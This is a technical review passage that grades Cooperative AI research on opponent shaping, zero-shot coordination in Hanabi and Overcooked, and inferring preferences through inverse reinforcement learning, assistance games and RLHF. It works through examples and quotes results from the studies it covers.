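Here Δθ2 is the change agent 2 is about to make to θ2 as it learns. LOLA assumes that agent 2 is a naive learner, so Δθ2 equals a step size η multiplied by the slope of V2 with respect to θ2. That slope depends on θ1, so agent 1 can influence Δθ2 through its choice of θ1.

The iterated Prisoner's Dilemma shows the effect. In the version that Foerster and colleagues used, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −3. Cooperating therefore lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 2, whatever the other player does.

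For a simplified calculation, suppose agent 1 cooperates with probability a after agent 2 has cooperated, and with probability b after agent 2 has defected. Agent 2 cooperates with probability q regardless of what has happened. Agent 1's average rate of cooperation is b + (a − b)q, and if future rewards count as much as present ones, the average payoffs per round are:

- V1 = −2 − [b + (a − b)q] + 2q
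- V2 = −2 − q + 2[b + (a − b)q]

The slope of V2 with respect to q is 2(a − b) − 1. So agent 2 will learn to cooperate more if a exceeds b by more than one half, and less if the difference is smaller, as it is when the other agent treats cooperation and defection alike.

Now let a, b and q all start at 0.5. If agent 1 is naive, it looks at how V1 changes with a and b. Both slopes are −0.5, so it lowers both probabilities and drifts toward constant defection. A LOLA agent adds the effect on agent 2's learning. Raising a increases agent 2's next step by 2η, raising b reduces it by 2η, and agent 1 gains 2 for each unit by which q rises. With η at 0.25, the two slopes become:

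- for a: −0.5 + 2 × 2 × 0.25 = +0.5
- for b: −0.5 − 2 × 2 × 0.25 = −1.5

Agent 1 now becomes more willing to cooperate after the other agent cooperates, and much less willing after it defects. This early form of tit-for-tat comes entirely from Agent 1's self-interest.

Foerster and colleagues found that pairs of LOLA agents played tit-for-tat 81% of the time in the full game, where both agents could respond to the previous round. These pairs averaged −1.06 a round, close to the −1 of full cooperation, while pairs of naive learners averaged −1.98.

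| Pair | Agent 1's payoff | Agent 2's payoff |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Naive and naive | −1.99 | −1.99 |
| LOLA and naive | −1.28 | −1.54 |
| LOLA and LOLA | −1.04 | −1.04 |

This comparison suits a test of joint benefit because the agents differ only in whether they take the other's learning into account. Replacing one naive learner with a LOLA agent made both players better off, though the LOLA agent gained more. LOLA also had the highest average payoff in a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament against several older learning algorithms, so its success did not depend on playing against copies of itself.

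But LOLA relies on information that few real partners would give. In its basic form, it uses the other agent's policy directly. It also requires the other agent's rewards and an assumption about how that agent learns. Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA without access to the policy in the Coin Game. A red and a blue agent each get a point for any coin they pick up, but when one takes a coin of the other's color, the other loses two points. Naive learners took coins of both colors indiscriminately. When LOLA agents had access to each other's policies, about 80% of the coins they took were their own color. When they had to estimate the policies from behavior, the figure fell to about 60%, only modestly better than the 50% expected from indiscriminate collecting.

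Later researchers worked on LOLA's assumptions. *COLA* (2022) points out that two LOLA agents each wrongly treat the other as naive, and calls the resulting behavior "arrogant" because each expects to shape the other without being shaped. It makes the agents' assumptions about each other consistent. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) modifies the update itself, and *LOQA* (2024) adapts the approach to opponents that learn by estimating the value of each action. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (M-FOS, 2022) treats the other agent's whole course of learning as a longer game. Its four authors include Foerster and Schroeder de Witt, who held the Cooperative AI Foundation's Oxford grant at the time. The Foundation may therefore deserve some credit for this line of work, although LOLA is older than both the Foundation and the agenda.

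By 2025 the methods could handle larger problems. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) applies Advantage Alignment, which works with more than two agents and incomplete information. This method adds a term for an action's effect on other agents to the usual measure of how good the action is. If an agent's past interactions have gone better than expected, the term favors actions that benefit the other agents, and if they have gone worse, it favors actions that hurt them. The resulting behavior resembles tit-for-tat, and the method doesn't need to explicitly calculate the other agents' next learning step.

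In *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, Leonardos and Du (2026) try to remove the need for privileged access to information about the opponent. They note that LOLA and M-FOS require the opponent's parameters, policy, rewards or learning rule even after training. Their method, DUOS, uses machine learning to discover a rule for updating the agent's policy, instead of having researchers derive one. The rule does not use the opponent's policy or parameters, and its behavior is consistent with opponent shaping. DUOS came first in their tournament, both in average score and when playing against itself. If other groups confirm these results, DUOS would answer the most serious objection to LOLA.

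Predicting how a partner learns can lead an agent to play tit-for-tat or to exploit the partner, depending on the game and on how the partner responds. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), a language-model agent learned to shape how another agent learned in the iterated Prisoner's Dilemma. The other agent averaged a payoff of 0.1 per round, less than it would have received from mutual defection.

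### The grade for behavior

| Test | Mark | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction | Met | ToMnet (2018), LIAM (2020), MIX (2026) |
| Generalization | Partly met | ToMnet (2018), MIX (2026), DUOS (2026) |
| Use in action | Met | LIAM (2020), Petran and Edelkamp's agent (2026) |
| Joint benefit | Partly met | LOLA (2017), LIAM (2020), DUOS (2026) |

All these marks are based on experiments with artificial agents in small games, without human partners. Someone who thinks the agenda was mainly about people or busy roads could reasonably lower both "met" marks to "partly met". I kept them at "met" because separate groups succeeded in several kinds of game, and the narrow range of opponents already counts against the systems under generalization.

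The strongest evidence that agents use their models of other agents when choosing actions is that Petran and Edelkamp's agent lost its lead without the heatmap. Papoudakis and colleagues found further support with LIAM. A version trained to reconstruct the agent's own observations and actions instead of its partner's earned the lowest reward of all the variants they tried, so the benefit came from information about the partner and not just from a larger network.

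Showing generalization would require tests on agents that differ in kind from those in training, not just new agents trained the same way. Experiments with the card game Hanabi and the cooking game Overcooked come closer to this.

The mark for joint benefit is the hardest to settle. LIAM improved a reward that both partners shared, but only with familiar partners and no conflict of interest. LOLA provides stronger evidence because it produced gains for both sides in a mixed-motive game, but it lost most of its advantage in the Coin Game when it had to infer the other agent's policy. The mark could rise to "met" if other groups find that DUOS brings similar gains for both players, including in some experiments with exploitative partners.

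## Scoring hidden information and recursive beliefs: cooperating with unfamiliar partners

LIAM and MIX were tested mostly with partners and opponents much like those from training. For a harder test, researchers usually use the games Hanabi and Overcooked and pair an agent with a partner it has never encountered. They call this zero-shot coordination because the two cannot practice together first. The partner is often an agent trained separately with the same learning algorithm. If the partner may instead be a person or an agent trained with a different algorithm, researchers usually call the problem ad-hoc teamplay.

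### What a hint conveys

In two-player Hanabi, each player holds five cards that only the other can see. The deck has ten cards in each of five colors: three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The players build a stack in each color from 1 up to 5 and score a point for every card they add, so the maximum is 25. On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or use one of eight shared hint tokens to give a hint. To give a hint, the player names a color or a number and points out all of the partner's cards that match. The team loses one of its three lives when a player plays a card that doesn't fit, and under the usual rules a team that loses all three scores zero.

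Suppose Ann and Ben have just started a game. Ben sees no green cards in Ann's hand, and Ann tells him that exactly one of his own cards is green. Taken literally, this means that the card could be any of the ten green cards in the deck. Only the three green 1s are playable at this point, so the chance that Ben can play the card is 3 in 10.

But Ann chose this hint over others and paid a token for it. Suppose Ben thinks she would be eight times as likely to give it if the card were playable. By Bayes' rule, the probability becomes:

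(0.3 × 8) / (0.3 × 8 + 0.7 × 1) = 2.4 / 3.1 ≈ 0.77

Ben should now seriously consider playing the card. He could be certain it was playable if the two had agreed to name a color only when that was the case.

Ben has learned something about the world, the identity of his card, from another agent's choice, which is the ability the scorecard's first row covers. He has also used a recursive belief, since he assumes that Ann expected him to draw the right conclusion. Dafoe and colleagues mention Hanabi as a game in which such reasoning probably matters, and Bard and colleagues proposed it as a benchmark for the same reason.

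### Self-play and the lever game

Self-play means training an agent with copies of itself. In a cooperative game, the copies can settle on any convention that works for them, but an unfamiliar partner won't know it. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with ten levers. Two players who can't communicate each choose a lever, and they get a reward only if they choose the same one. The reward is 1 for nine of the levers and 0.9 for the tenth.

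In self-play, an agent settles on one of the nine levers, perhaps the fourth, and earns 1 every time with its copy. An agent from another training run also settles on one of the nine, but has no reason to prefer the fourth. The two match with probability 1/9 and earn about 0.11 on average. They would earn 0.9 if they both chose the odd lever, but self-play steers agents away from it.

Other-Play corrects this by changing the labels during training. The programmer supplies the game's symmetries, which are relabelings that leave the game unchanged, such as any reordering of the nine equal levers. Self-play looks for the policies π1 and π2 that maximize the joint payoff J(π1, π2). Other-Play maximizes the average of J(π1, φ(π2)), where φ is a random relabeling. Suppose an agent chooses one of the nine levers with total probability x and the odd lever with probability 1 − x. Its expected payoff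 with a relabeled copy is:

x²/9 + 0.9(1 − x)²

This is highest when x is zero, so the agent learns to choose the odd lever.

In Hanabi, the symmetries are swaps of the five colors. Hu and colleagues used SAD, a strong self-play method, to train twelve agents that differed in network design or random seed. The agents averaged 23.97 points with their own copies but only 2.52 with each other (the cross-play score). One agent named a particular color to mean "discard your first card", but its partner understood it to mean "play your second card". Other-Play raised the cross-play score to 15.32. An extra training task, in which agents predicted whether their own cards were playable, raised it to 17.65 without Other-Play and to 22.07 with it.

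Twenty members of a board game club then each played one game with the best Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. They ran out of lives in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and 85% with the self-play agent, but kept the points they had earned. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in seed, so a high cross-play score doesn't guarantee success with people.

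Relabeling colors also leaves some private codes intact. One agent used a hint of any color to mean "play your fifth card", a code that stays the same however the colors are swapped. Researchers must also supply the symmetries by hand, a limitation that *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) addresses by learning them, including equivalences that go beyond relabeling.

### Off-belief learning

*Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) went further by controlling how agents interpret each other's actions. An off-belief learner interprets past actions as if they came from a fixed base policy, but plans as if everyone will follow the new, better policy from now on. Training has four steps.

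1. Choose a base policy, π0. The usual choice is one that acts at random.
2. Train a belief model that guesses the player's hidden cards from what the player has observed, on the assumption that π0 made all the past moves.
3. Train the new policy, π1, on imagined continuations. At each turn, draw a possible hand from the belief model, try an action, simulate the partner's reply under π1, and use the resulting rewards to update π1.
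4. To add a level of reasoning, make π1 the base policy and repeat.

The belief model weights each possible hand h by P(h) times the probability that π0 would have taken the observed actions if h were the true hand. A random π0 is equally likely to take those actions whatever the hand is, so that factor cancels out and leaves only literal information. A level-1 Ben would therefore keep his estimate at 0.3. At level 2, he assumes Ann's earlier moves came from a level-1 player, who tends to give hints about useful cards, so he can infer something about his card from her choice of hint.

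The method works because it separates past from future. Hu and colleagues show this with a game where Ann sees either a cat or a dog and Ben has to guess which. A right guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 10. Ann can switch on a light for free, pay 5 to let Ben see the animal, or quit and collect 1. Self-play agents use the light as a code, so with a stranger they earn 10 if their codes match and lose 10 if they don't. A player who expects a random partner quits, because a random partner would waste any information. A level-1 off-belief learner doesn't assume that the light means anything, but it expects a sensible guess, so it pays to show the animal and earns 5 with any partner trained the same way.

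In theory, a given base policy leads to exactly one new policy, so separate training runs should produce the same result. The Hanabi results are close to this. The last column gives average scores when paired with a program that learned to imitate human players.

| Agent | With its own copy | With a separately trained agent | With the human imitator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAD (self-play) | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
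| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief, level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 16.54 |
| Off-belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

Level-1 agents score nearly 21 in Hanabi without interpreting their partners' actions, so a score of 21 doesn't prove that an agent understands why its partner does things. The improvement at level 2 is better evidence, with scores rising by about 2.4 points with a separately trained agent and 2.5 with the human imitator. More than 60% of the cards that level-1 agents played were ones whose color and number they knew, while higher-level agents relied more on what their partners' behavior implied.

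Further levels helped much less and sometimes hurt. With an Other-Play agent that communicated mainly through numbers, the score fell from 15.99 at level 2 to 14.46 at level 4.

An older approach, k-level reasoning, also starts from a random player and trains each level to respond to the level below. Hu and colleagues tried it in 2020 but did not get good cross-play. In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained all the levels at the same time and reported competitive results, including when playing with a humanlike program.

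### Human partners and human proxies in Hanabi

*Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022) provides the most direct comparison with human players. Under random usernames, people played Hanabi with two AI agents and with human experts who had each played for more than 500 hours. Both AI agents outscored the experts overall when paired with strangers, but the experts had a clear lead when the stranger was another expert. This doesn't establish that machines are better partners, because there were few games in each group and advanced players mostly play with people they know.

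Tests with people are expensive and hard to repeat, so Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, built programs to serve as proxies for human players. They trained the programs to imitate moves from 101,096 two-player games on the site hanab.live, then improved them through self-play with a penalty for departing from the human style. Programs trained only to imitate were brittle, scoring zero in 11–18% of two-player games with their own copies, compared with 0.1% or less for the finished proxies. Researchers can't download the proxies, but they can register an experiment and play 1,000 games with them.

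The challenge also measures how well each agent predicts the moves in unseen human games. A lower prediction loss is better.

| Agent (two players) | Average score with proxies | Prediction loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 21.04 | 1.33 |
| Agent trained to partner a human imitator | 19.41 | 10.82 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.01 | 3.52 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 | 7.81 |
| Self-play | 10.16 | 12.60 |
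| Imitator trained on 1,858 human games | 2.12 | 0.86 |
| The human proxies themselves | 22.76 | 0.54 |

Off-belief learning came within two points of the proxies without using any human data. Its score is higher than the 16.76 it got with the human imitator in 2021, but at least part of that difference probably comes from a more robust partner.

The imitator had the lowest prediction loss of any entrant but the worst score, while the agent trained to partner with an imitator had a very high loss and the second-best score. This supports treating the ability to predict a partner as separate from the ability to act on those predictions. However, the loss is a flawed measure of how well an agent understands its partner, because it measures whether the agent would choose the same move as a human in the same position, and a good partner may play differently from the person it is helping.

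The proxies may not resemble casual players, because all the human games follow a family of strategies popular on hanab.live. Dizdarević and colleagues had not yet tested the proxies in live games with people. They also evaluated a language model, and *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) uses Hanabi to test language models too.

### Overcooked and diverse partners

Overcooked is a video game about cooking in a shared kitchen. In the research version, two cooks move around a grid, put ingredients in pots and deliver soup. They receive the same reward for each delivery, and both can see the entire kitchen. The difficulty is coordinating with a partner who may prefer a different pot or block the way.

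In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained an agent with many kinds of partner. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, first trains 32 agents in self-play, each from a different random start. It saves three versions of each agent: untrained, halfway to its final reward, and fully trained. A new agent then learns to cooperate with all 96. These partners no longer learn, so the new agent has to adapt to them. For example, if two cooks meet head-on, it has to be ready for a partner who steps left or right.

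Training with the less skilled partners was essential. When paired with a program that imitated human players, Fictitious Co-Play averaged 10.6 deliveries a game, but only 4.7 if it had trained with the experts alone. With an untrained partner, training with the experts alone reduced the average from 8.6 to 1.0.

Strouse and colleagues then recruited 114 people online, who each played with agents from every training method. Fictitious Co-Play agents scored significantly higher with people than self-play agents did. They also outscored agents trained with a model of human play, and participants preferred them to all the alternatives. According to He's (2021) summary for the technology site Synced, they also coordinated their movements with people best.

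### OvercookedV2 and hidden recipes

Agents in Overcooked can fail with strangers without misunderstanding them, simply because the game reaches a position they never saw in training. If an unfamiliar partner puts a plate on an unusual counter, an agent that has never seen a plate there may stop working altogether. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) tested how much this matters in *OvercookedV2*. They let separately trained agents play each other, saved every tenth position, and started new training games from those positions. Each agent still trained only with itself, so the agents had no chance to agree on conventions with each other.

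In one layout, ordinary self-play agents averaged 163 points with copies of themselves and 59 with unfamiliar partners. With the varied starting positions, they averaged 184 and 140. In another layout, the varied positions reduced the gap from 61 points to 8. Gessler and colleagues concluded that most failures in the original game came from unfamiliar positions and that the game is unsuitable as a test of zero-shot coordination. Their result also weakens the evidence from Fictitious Co-Play, because its many partners must have led it into many unusual positions.

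OvercookedV2 introduces hidden information. In the Demo Cook layouts, one cook sees the recipe and the other has to infer it from the ingredients its partner carries or puts in the pot. In the protocol layouts, no signal has a preset meaning, but agents see whether each delivery was correct and could use this feedback to develop a code as they play. Agents lose points for wrong deliveries. The table gives average scores for the simpler version of each layout.

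| Method | Demo Cook, own copies | Demo Cook, strangers | Protocol, own copies | Protocol, strangers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Self-play | 172 | 36 | 145 | −81 |
| Self-play, varied starts | 170 | 112 | 161 | −55 |
| Other-Play | 149 | 47 | 121 | −3 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 22 | 1 | 35 | 6 |

The score of 112 in Demo Cook suggests that agents can often work out a recipe from a stranger's cooking once they have seen enough positions. But no method did well with strangers in the protocol layouts, where agents have to adapt during the game. The comparison doesn't include off-belief learning, which Gessler and colleagues expected to struggle there. Hu and colleagues had already acknowledged that it doesn't learn a partner's conventions within a game. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026) proposed another method, and used the simpler Demo Cook layout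 to test whether information about a partner's attention helps.

### Varying the kitchen

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, varied the task instead of the partner. They trained an agent in self-play on kitchens from a generator that can produce about 10¹⁷ layouts. They compared it with Fictitious Co-Play and with E3T, a self-play method that adds randomness to the partner and trains a network to predict the partner's actions. Both comparison methods were trained on single layouts and scored zero on 100 new ones. The agent trained across many kitchens could cooperate on the new layouts, even with partners from separate training runs.

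Jha and colleagues also had 80 people play with the agents in two kitchens. The cross-environment agent hadn't trained in either kitchen, but the main comparison agents had. With people, it scored higher than Fictitious Co-Play but lower than E3T, and extra training in those kitchens didn't close the gap with E3T. Participants nevertheless rated the cross-environment agents as better partners, and the version without the extra training bumped into people least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that an agent that accommodates a weak player may score lower as a result.

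The Cooperative AI Foundation helped fund this work. It has less claim to credit for the main ideas in Hanabi research, since Other-Play came out before the agenda and off-belief learning followed only three months after it.

### Do these methods avoid modeling the partner?

Many of these agents have no explicit model of the partner. Other-Play removes certain arbitrary conventions, level-1 off-belief learning ignores what a partner's actions imply, and the cross-environment agent trains only with itself. A skeptic could say that these agents cooperate because their training removes the need to understand a partner.

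The agenda's definition of understanding answers much of this objection, because it includes implicit predictions. But an agent's behavior still has to fit what its partner does. An agent that can cope with a plate on an unusual counter is more robust, though that alone doesn't show that it understands the cook who put it there.

By this standard, a level-1 off-belief learning agent shows some understanding of behavior, because it gives hints that it expects its partner to use. It shows no ability to infer hidden information from a partner's choices, an ability that begins at level 2. E3T's scores with people suggest that explicit prediction may still have practical advantages, although E3T also differs from its rivals in other ways.

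### The grades for the world and recursive beliefs

The marks for recursive beliefs cover games only, so written questions about what one character thinks another believes could still change them.

| Test | The world | Recursive beliefs in games | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction | Met | Partly met | LIAM (2020), off-belief learning (2021); for beliefs, also ToMnet (2018) |
| Generalization | Partly met | Partly met | Off-belief learning (tested in 2021 and 2025); for the world, also OvercookedV2 agents (2025) |
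| Use in action | Met | Partly met | Off-belief learning (2021); for the world, also LIAM (2020) |
| Joint benefit | Partly met | Partly met | Off-belief learning (2021) |

The two "met" marks for the world depend on Hanabi and on LIAM, which inferred its own color from its partner's reactions. The Hanabi research comes from a small circle, and Jakob Foerster is an author of the papers on Other-Play, off-belief learning, k-level reasoning, OvercookedV2 and the human-proxy challenge. Without LIAM, it would be hard to say that separate groups had found the same ability.

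The generalization criterion is only partly met. Off-belief learning has succeeded with unfamiliar partners only in Hanabi, and the methods tested on OvercookedV2's hidden recipes did much worse with unfamiliar partners. The comparison between levels 1 and 2 is a good test of joint benefit, since the agents differ mainly in how they interpret past actions. But Hanabi players share every point, so the result is weak evidence about partners who have a reason to mislead each other.

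Recursive beliefs get lower marks because programmers fix the depth of reasoning in advance. A level-4 agent does not drop to level 1 when its partner is a beginner. An agent that scored higher by adjusting its depth to a new partner during play would justify raising the mark for use in action, especially if it also worked outside Hanabi.

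## Scoring preference inference: working out what another agent wants

Hanabi and Overcooked players know what their partners want because the rules give everyone the same score. In other settings, an agent often has to infer what another agent wants. The main technical approach is inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the reward function (a rule that gives a number to each action in each situation) that best explains an agent's behavior. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, relate the method to revealed preference, the idea in economics that choices show what people value. They also point out that the inferred reward has to be at least close to the true one if the aim is to learn what someone wants, but not if the aim is only to copy a skill.

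### Updating on a single step

To get from behavior to preferences, an observer needs an assumption about how preferences produce behavior. A common one is Boltzmann rationality, on which people make mistakes but make costly mistakes less often:

P(a) = exp(βQ(a)) / Σ exp(βQ(a′))

Here Q(a) is the total reward a person can expect after taking action a and choosing well from then on, and the sum runs over all available actions. The number β sets how reliably the person picks the better action, from choosing at random when β is zero to almost always picking the best action when β is high.

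Suppose Dana is in a corridor, with a tea room three steps to her left and a coffee bar three steps to her right. Each step costs her 1. If she wants tea, going left costs 3 in total, while a step to the right means doubling back and costs 5. Q is therefore −3 for left and −5 for right. (The pleasure of the drink is the same either way and cancels out.) If she wants coffee, the two values swap. With β at 1:

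- P(left, if she wants tea) = e⁻³ / (e⁻³ + e⁻⁵) ≈ 0.88
- P(left, if she wants coffee) = e⁻⁵ / (e⁻³ + e⁻⁵) ≈ 0.12

An observer who thinks the two goals equally likely sees Dana step left. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she wants tea becomes:

(0.5 × 0.88) / (0.5 × 0.88 + 0.5 × 0.12) = 0.88

A second step to the left raises it to 0.98. But an observer who thinks Dana is careless, and sets β at 0.5, reaches only 0.73 after the first step. The observer's conclusion about her preferences therefore depends on how rational the observer assumes she is.

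### The anti-rational coffee-lover

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer can learn without that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p. The planner turns any reward function into behavior, so it contains all the person's skills, biases and mistakes. The observer sees only the resulting behavior, p(R).

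Every reward function is provably compatible with every pattern of behavior, because a planner could ignore the reward function and always produce that behavior.

If Dana is a rational tea-lover, she steps left with probability 0.88. Now suppose she loves coffee but is anti-rational, meaning she favors whichever action serves her worst. That amounts to setting β to −1, and her probability of stepping left is e⁵ / (e⁵ + e³), which is again 0.88. The observer can't tell the two cases apart, however long it watches her walk the corridor. Observing her elsewhere doesn't help, because reversing both the reward and the planner leaves behavior unchanged everywhere. The difference matters because a helpful machine should bring her tea in the first case and coffee in the second.

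Complexity gives little reason to reject the theory that Dana is an anti-rational coffee-lover. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a theory's complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Reversing both adds very little to the program, so the two theories are about equally simple. Some absurd theories are among the simplest. In one, Dana wants nothing and just happens to behave this way. In another, she wants to do exactly what she does at every moment, so she never makes a mistake.

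Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that a realistic account of a person is longer than these absurd ones because it has to specify each bias in detail. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits changed how much people would pay for goods, and a full account would have to explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Their formal results assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the true account is the shortest.

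Inference can still work in practice. People constantly judge what others want, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation alone, and that a machine needs some of these "normative assumptions" too.

### Which assumptions help

Requiring β to be positive is one such assumption, and it rules out the anti-rational Dana. But it treats mistakes as random, when many human mistakes are systematic. A student who plays games the night before an exam may care a great deal about the exam but be bad at weighing the future. An observer who assumes ordinary patience will conclude that she doesn't care about the exam.

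Even an observer with the right planner can't recover the absolute values of a person's options, because Boltzmann probabilities depend only on differences in value. With β at 1, someone who chooses tea twice as often as coffee values it more by ln 2, or about 0.69. The values could be 0.69 and 0, or 100.69 and 100. A fixed reference point solves this. If the observer knows that having no drink is worth zero, and the person chooses tea four times as often as no drink, then tea is worth ln 4, or about 1.39, and coffee about 0.69. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a general condition of this kind from van der Laan and colleagues (2026), under which the observer can identify the reward exactly if some known policy has an expected reward of zero in every situation.

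Skalse and Abate show that, for the standard models of behavior, the remaining ambiguity does no harm as long as the machine uses the inferred reward in the environment where it was learned, but success is not guaranteed in a new environment. These models tolerate some errors in their assumptions, but a mild error about how much a person discounts the future, or about how actions change the environment, can make the inferred reward badly wrong.

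Better models of human bias should therefore help, and some evidence suggests they do. Skalse and Abate report that Chan, Critch and Dragan found large errors with wrong models and smaller errors as the models improved. In *Human irrationality* (2021), Chan and colleagues add that a bias can be informative. In their example, a rational person moves away from a hole regardless of what the nearby rewards are worth, so an observer learns nothing about the rewards from the move. An optimist risks the hole to head for the larger reward, so the observer learns which reward is larger.

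False beliefs add another difficulty. Dana may be going left because she wrongly thinks the coffee bar is there. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) finds that behavior only partly reveals an agent's model of the world, which limits how well we can predict what it will do in new situations.

### Helping while still unsure

In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the machine watches first and acts later. In an assistance game, a person and a machine act in the same environment and receive the same reward, but at the start only the person knows what the reward depends on. The machine has to help while it is still learning the goal. It can benefit from watching the person or asking questions, and it can hold back when acting on a wrong guess would be harmful.

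Assistance games date from 2014, and until recently they had around ten possible goals or fewer, such as collecting lemons or gemstones. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built one with about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. An assistant helps a person build a house in a version of Minecraft, on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 blocks, from a blueprint that only the person can see. Each correct change to the building earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1, so the expected immediate reward for placing a block is positive only if the assistant is more than 50% sure of it. The assistant can help dig the foundation while knowing little about the goal, but it needs to know a lot to add the final decorations.

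A standard reinforcement learning method did badly at this. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues designed AssistanceZero to separate predicting the goal from acting on the prediction. As the person builds, a neural network predicts their next action and estimates how likely each type of block is at each location in the finished house. During training, the assistant uses these predictions to simulate what could happen next and choose its moves. In tests with the same simulated human, AssistanceZero built 27% of the house, and the best version of the standard method built 7%.

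The assistant also needs a model of how people pursue their goals, and the theoretical worry about wrong models mattered in practice. Laidlaw and colleagues first tried simulated humans that pursue reward nearly optimally. These predicted real players' actions poorly and built much faster than they did. Assistants trained with them were the least effective. A better model combined planning with imitation of 18 recorded games by five people. Because the researchers had assigned the houses in those games, they knew what each player was trying to build. This avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's problem by fixing the goal and learning the planner, but it only works if people pursue their own goals in much the same way as assigned ones.

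The next table gives results with this improved simulated human. The comparison assistant learned first to predict a builder's actions and then to imitate an expert human helper, much as developers train chatbots on examples of good answers.

| Assistant | House completed | Actions by the simulated human | Share built by the assistant |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Imitation of an expert | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
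| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Sixteen people then built a house alone and with each of three assistants, in varying order. On a five-point scale, they rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1, the imitation assistant's at 1.7 and an expert human's at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed that it learned from corrections. When a player broke one or two wrong blocks, it removed others like them.

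That behavior is good evidence that the assistant was inferring the particular person's goal and not just building typical houses. The houses were new to the assistant, though they came from the same collection as those in training. Every player also had a complete blueprint, so the goals were very different from the preferences that worried Dafoe and colleagues, which people can't fully state.

### Combining actions with words

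Bayesian inverse planning is a more explicit way to infer goals. For each candidate goal, the program works out what a reasonable planner would do, compares this with what the person did, and updates its probabilities, as Dana's observer did. Planning for every candidate goal takes a lot of computation. Tan's grant proposal, *Scaling a Rational Approach to Cooperative Intelligence*, describes Sequential Inverse Plan Search, a 2020 method, as 100 to 1,000 times faster than earlier ones.

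A successor from 2024, Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Plan Search (CLIPS), also takes account of what the person says. It uses a language model for the words, and planning and probabilistic inference for the rest. Dana's case shows why the combination is useful. After her first step to the left, the odds are about 7.4 to 1 that she wants tea. Suppose she then asks someone to fetch the milk, and the observer thinks a coffee drinker is three times as likely to say this. The odds fall to about 2.5 to 1, a probability of 0.71. The request alone would have pointed to coffee, and the step alone left little doubt about tea. (The calculation assumes that, once the goal is fixed, her step doesn't affect what she says.)

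Tan, who led the work and wrote the proposal, has an interest in presenting it favorably. Laidlaw and colleagues class the 2024 study as a small-scale assistance game, and warn that planning-based simulated humans, which the study used, can differ significantly from real people. CLIPS therefore supports the idea that machines can combine actions and language, but adds little evidence that they can do so with a wide range of human goals.

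Chatbots face a version of the same problem whenever a user's request is vague. Tan argues that current assistants often misread what users intend, especially when instructions are ambiguous. Tan presents this as motivation for a research program rather than as a test result, and it may not hold for the newest models. A convincing test would give a model the same vague request from users with different histories, including some with unusual tastes. Otherwise, the model could score well by knowing what most people like.

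### Whether learning from comparisons counts

Developers of chatbots already infer preferences on a large scale, through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A reward model then learns to score answers so that its scores account for these choices, usually on the assumption that:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

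Here r is the score. This is the Boltzmann model again, with two options and β = 1. The developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

There is a good case that training chatbots on human comparisons delivers on the 2020 agenda. Dafoe and colleagues include comparisons as one method of preference learning, and a chatbot trained this way takes people's preferences into account when it acts.

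The case against starts with a distinction in the agenda itself. Dafoe and colleagues call the relationship between a machine and the person it serves a "vertical" problem, which belongs largely to AI alignment. They see the "horizontal" problem, between parties whose separate interests all deserve weight, as the heart of Cooperative AI. They describe successful alignment, in which the machine and its user want the same thing, as an edge case of cooperation. On this reading, RLHF gives a machine its goals and does not teach it to understand someone else's.

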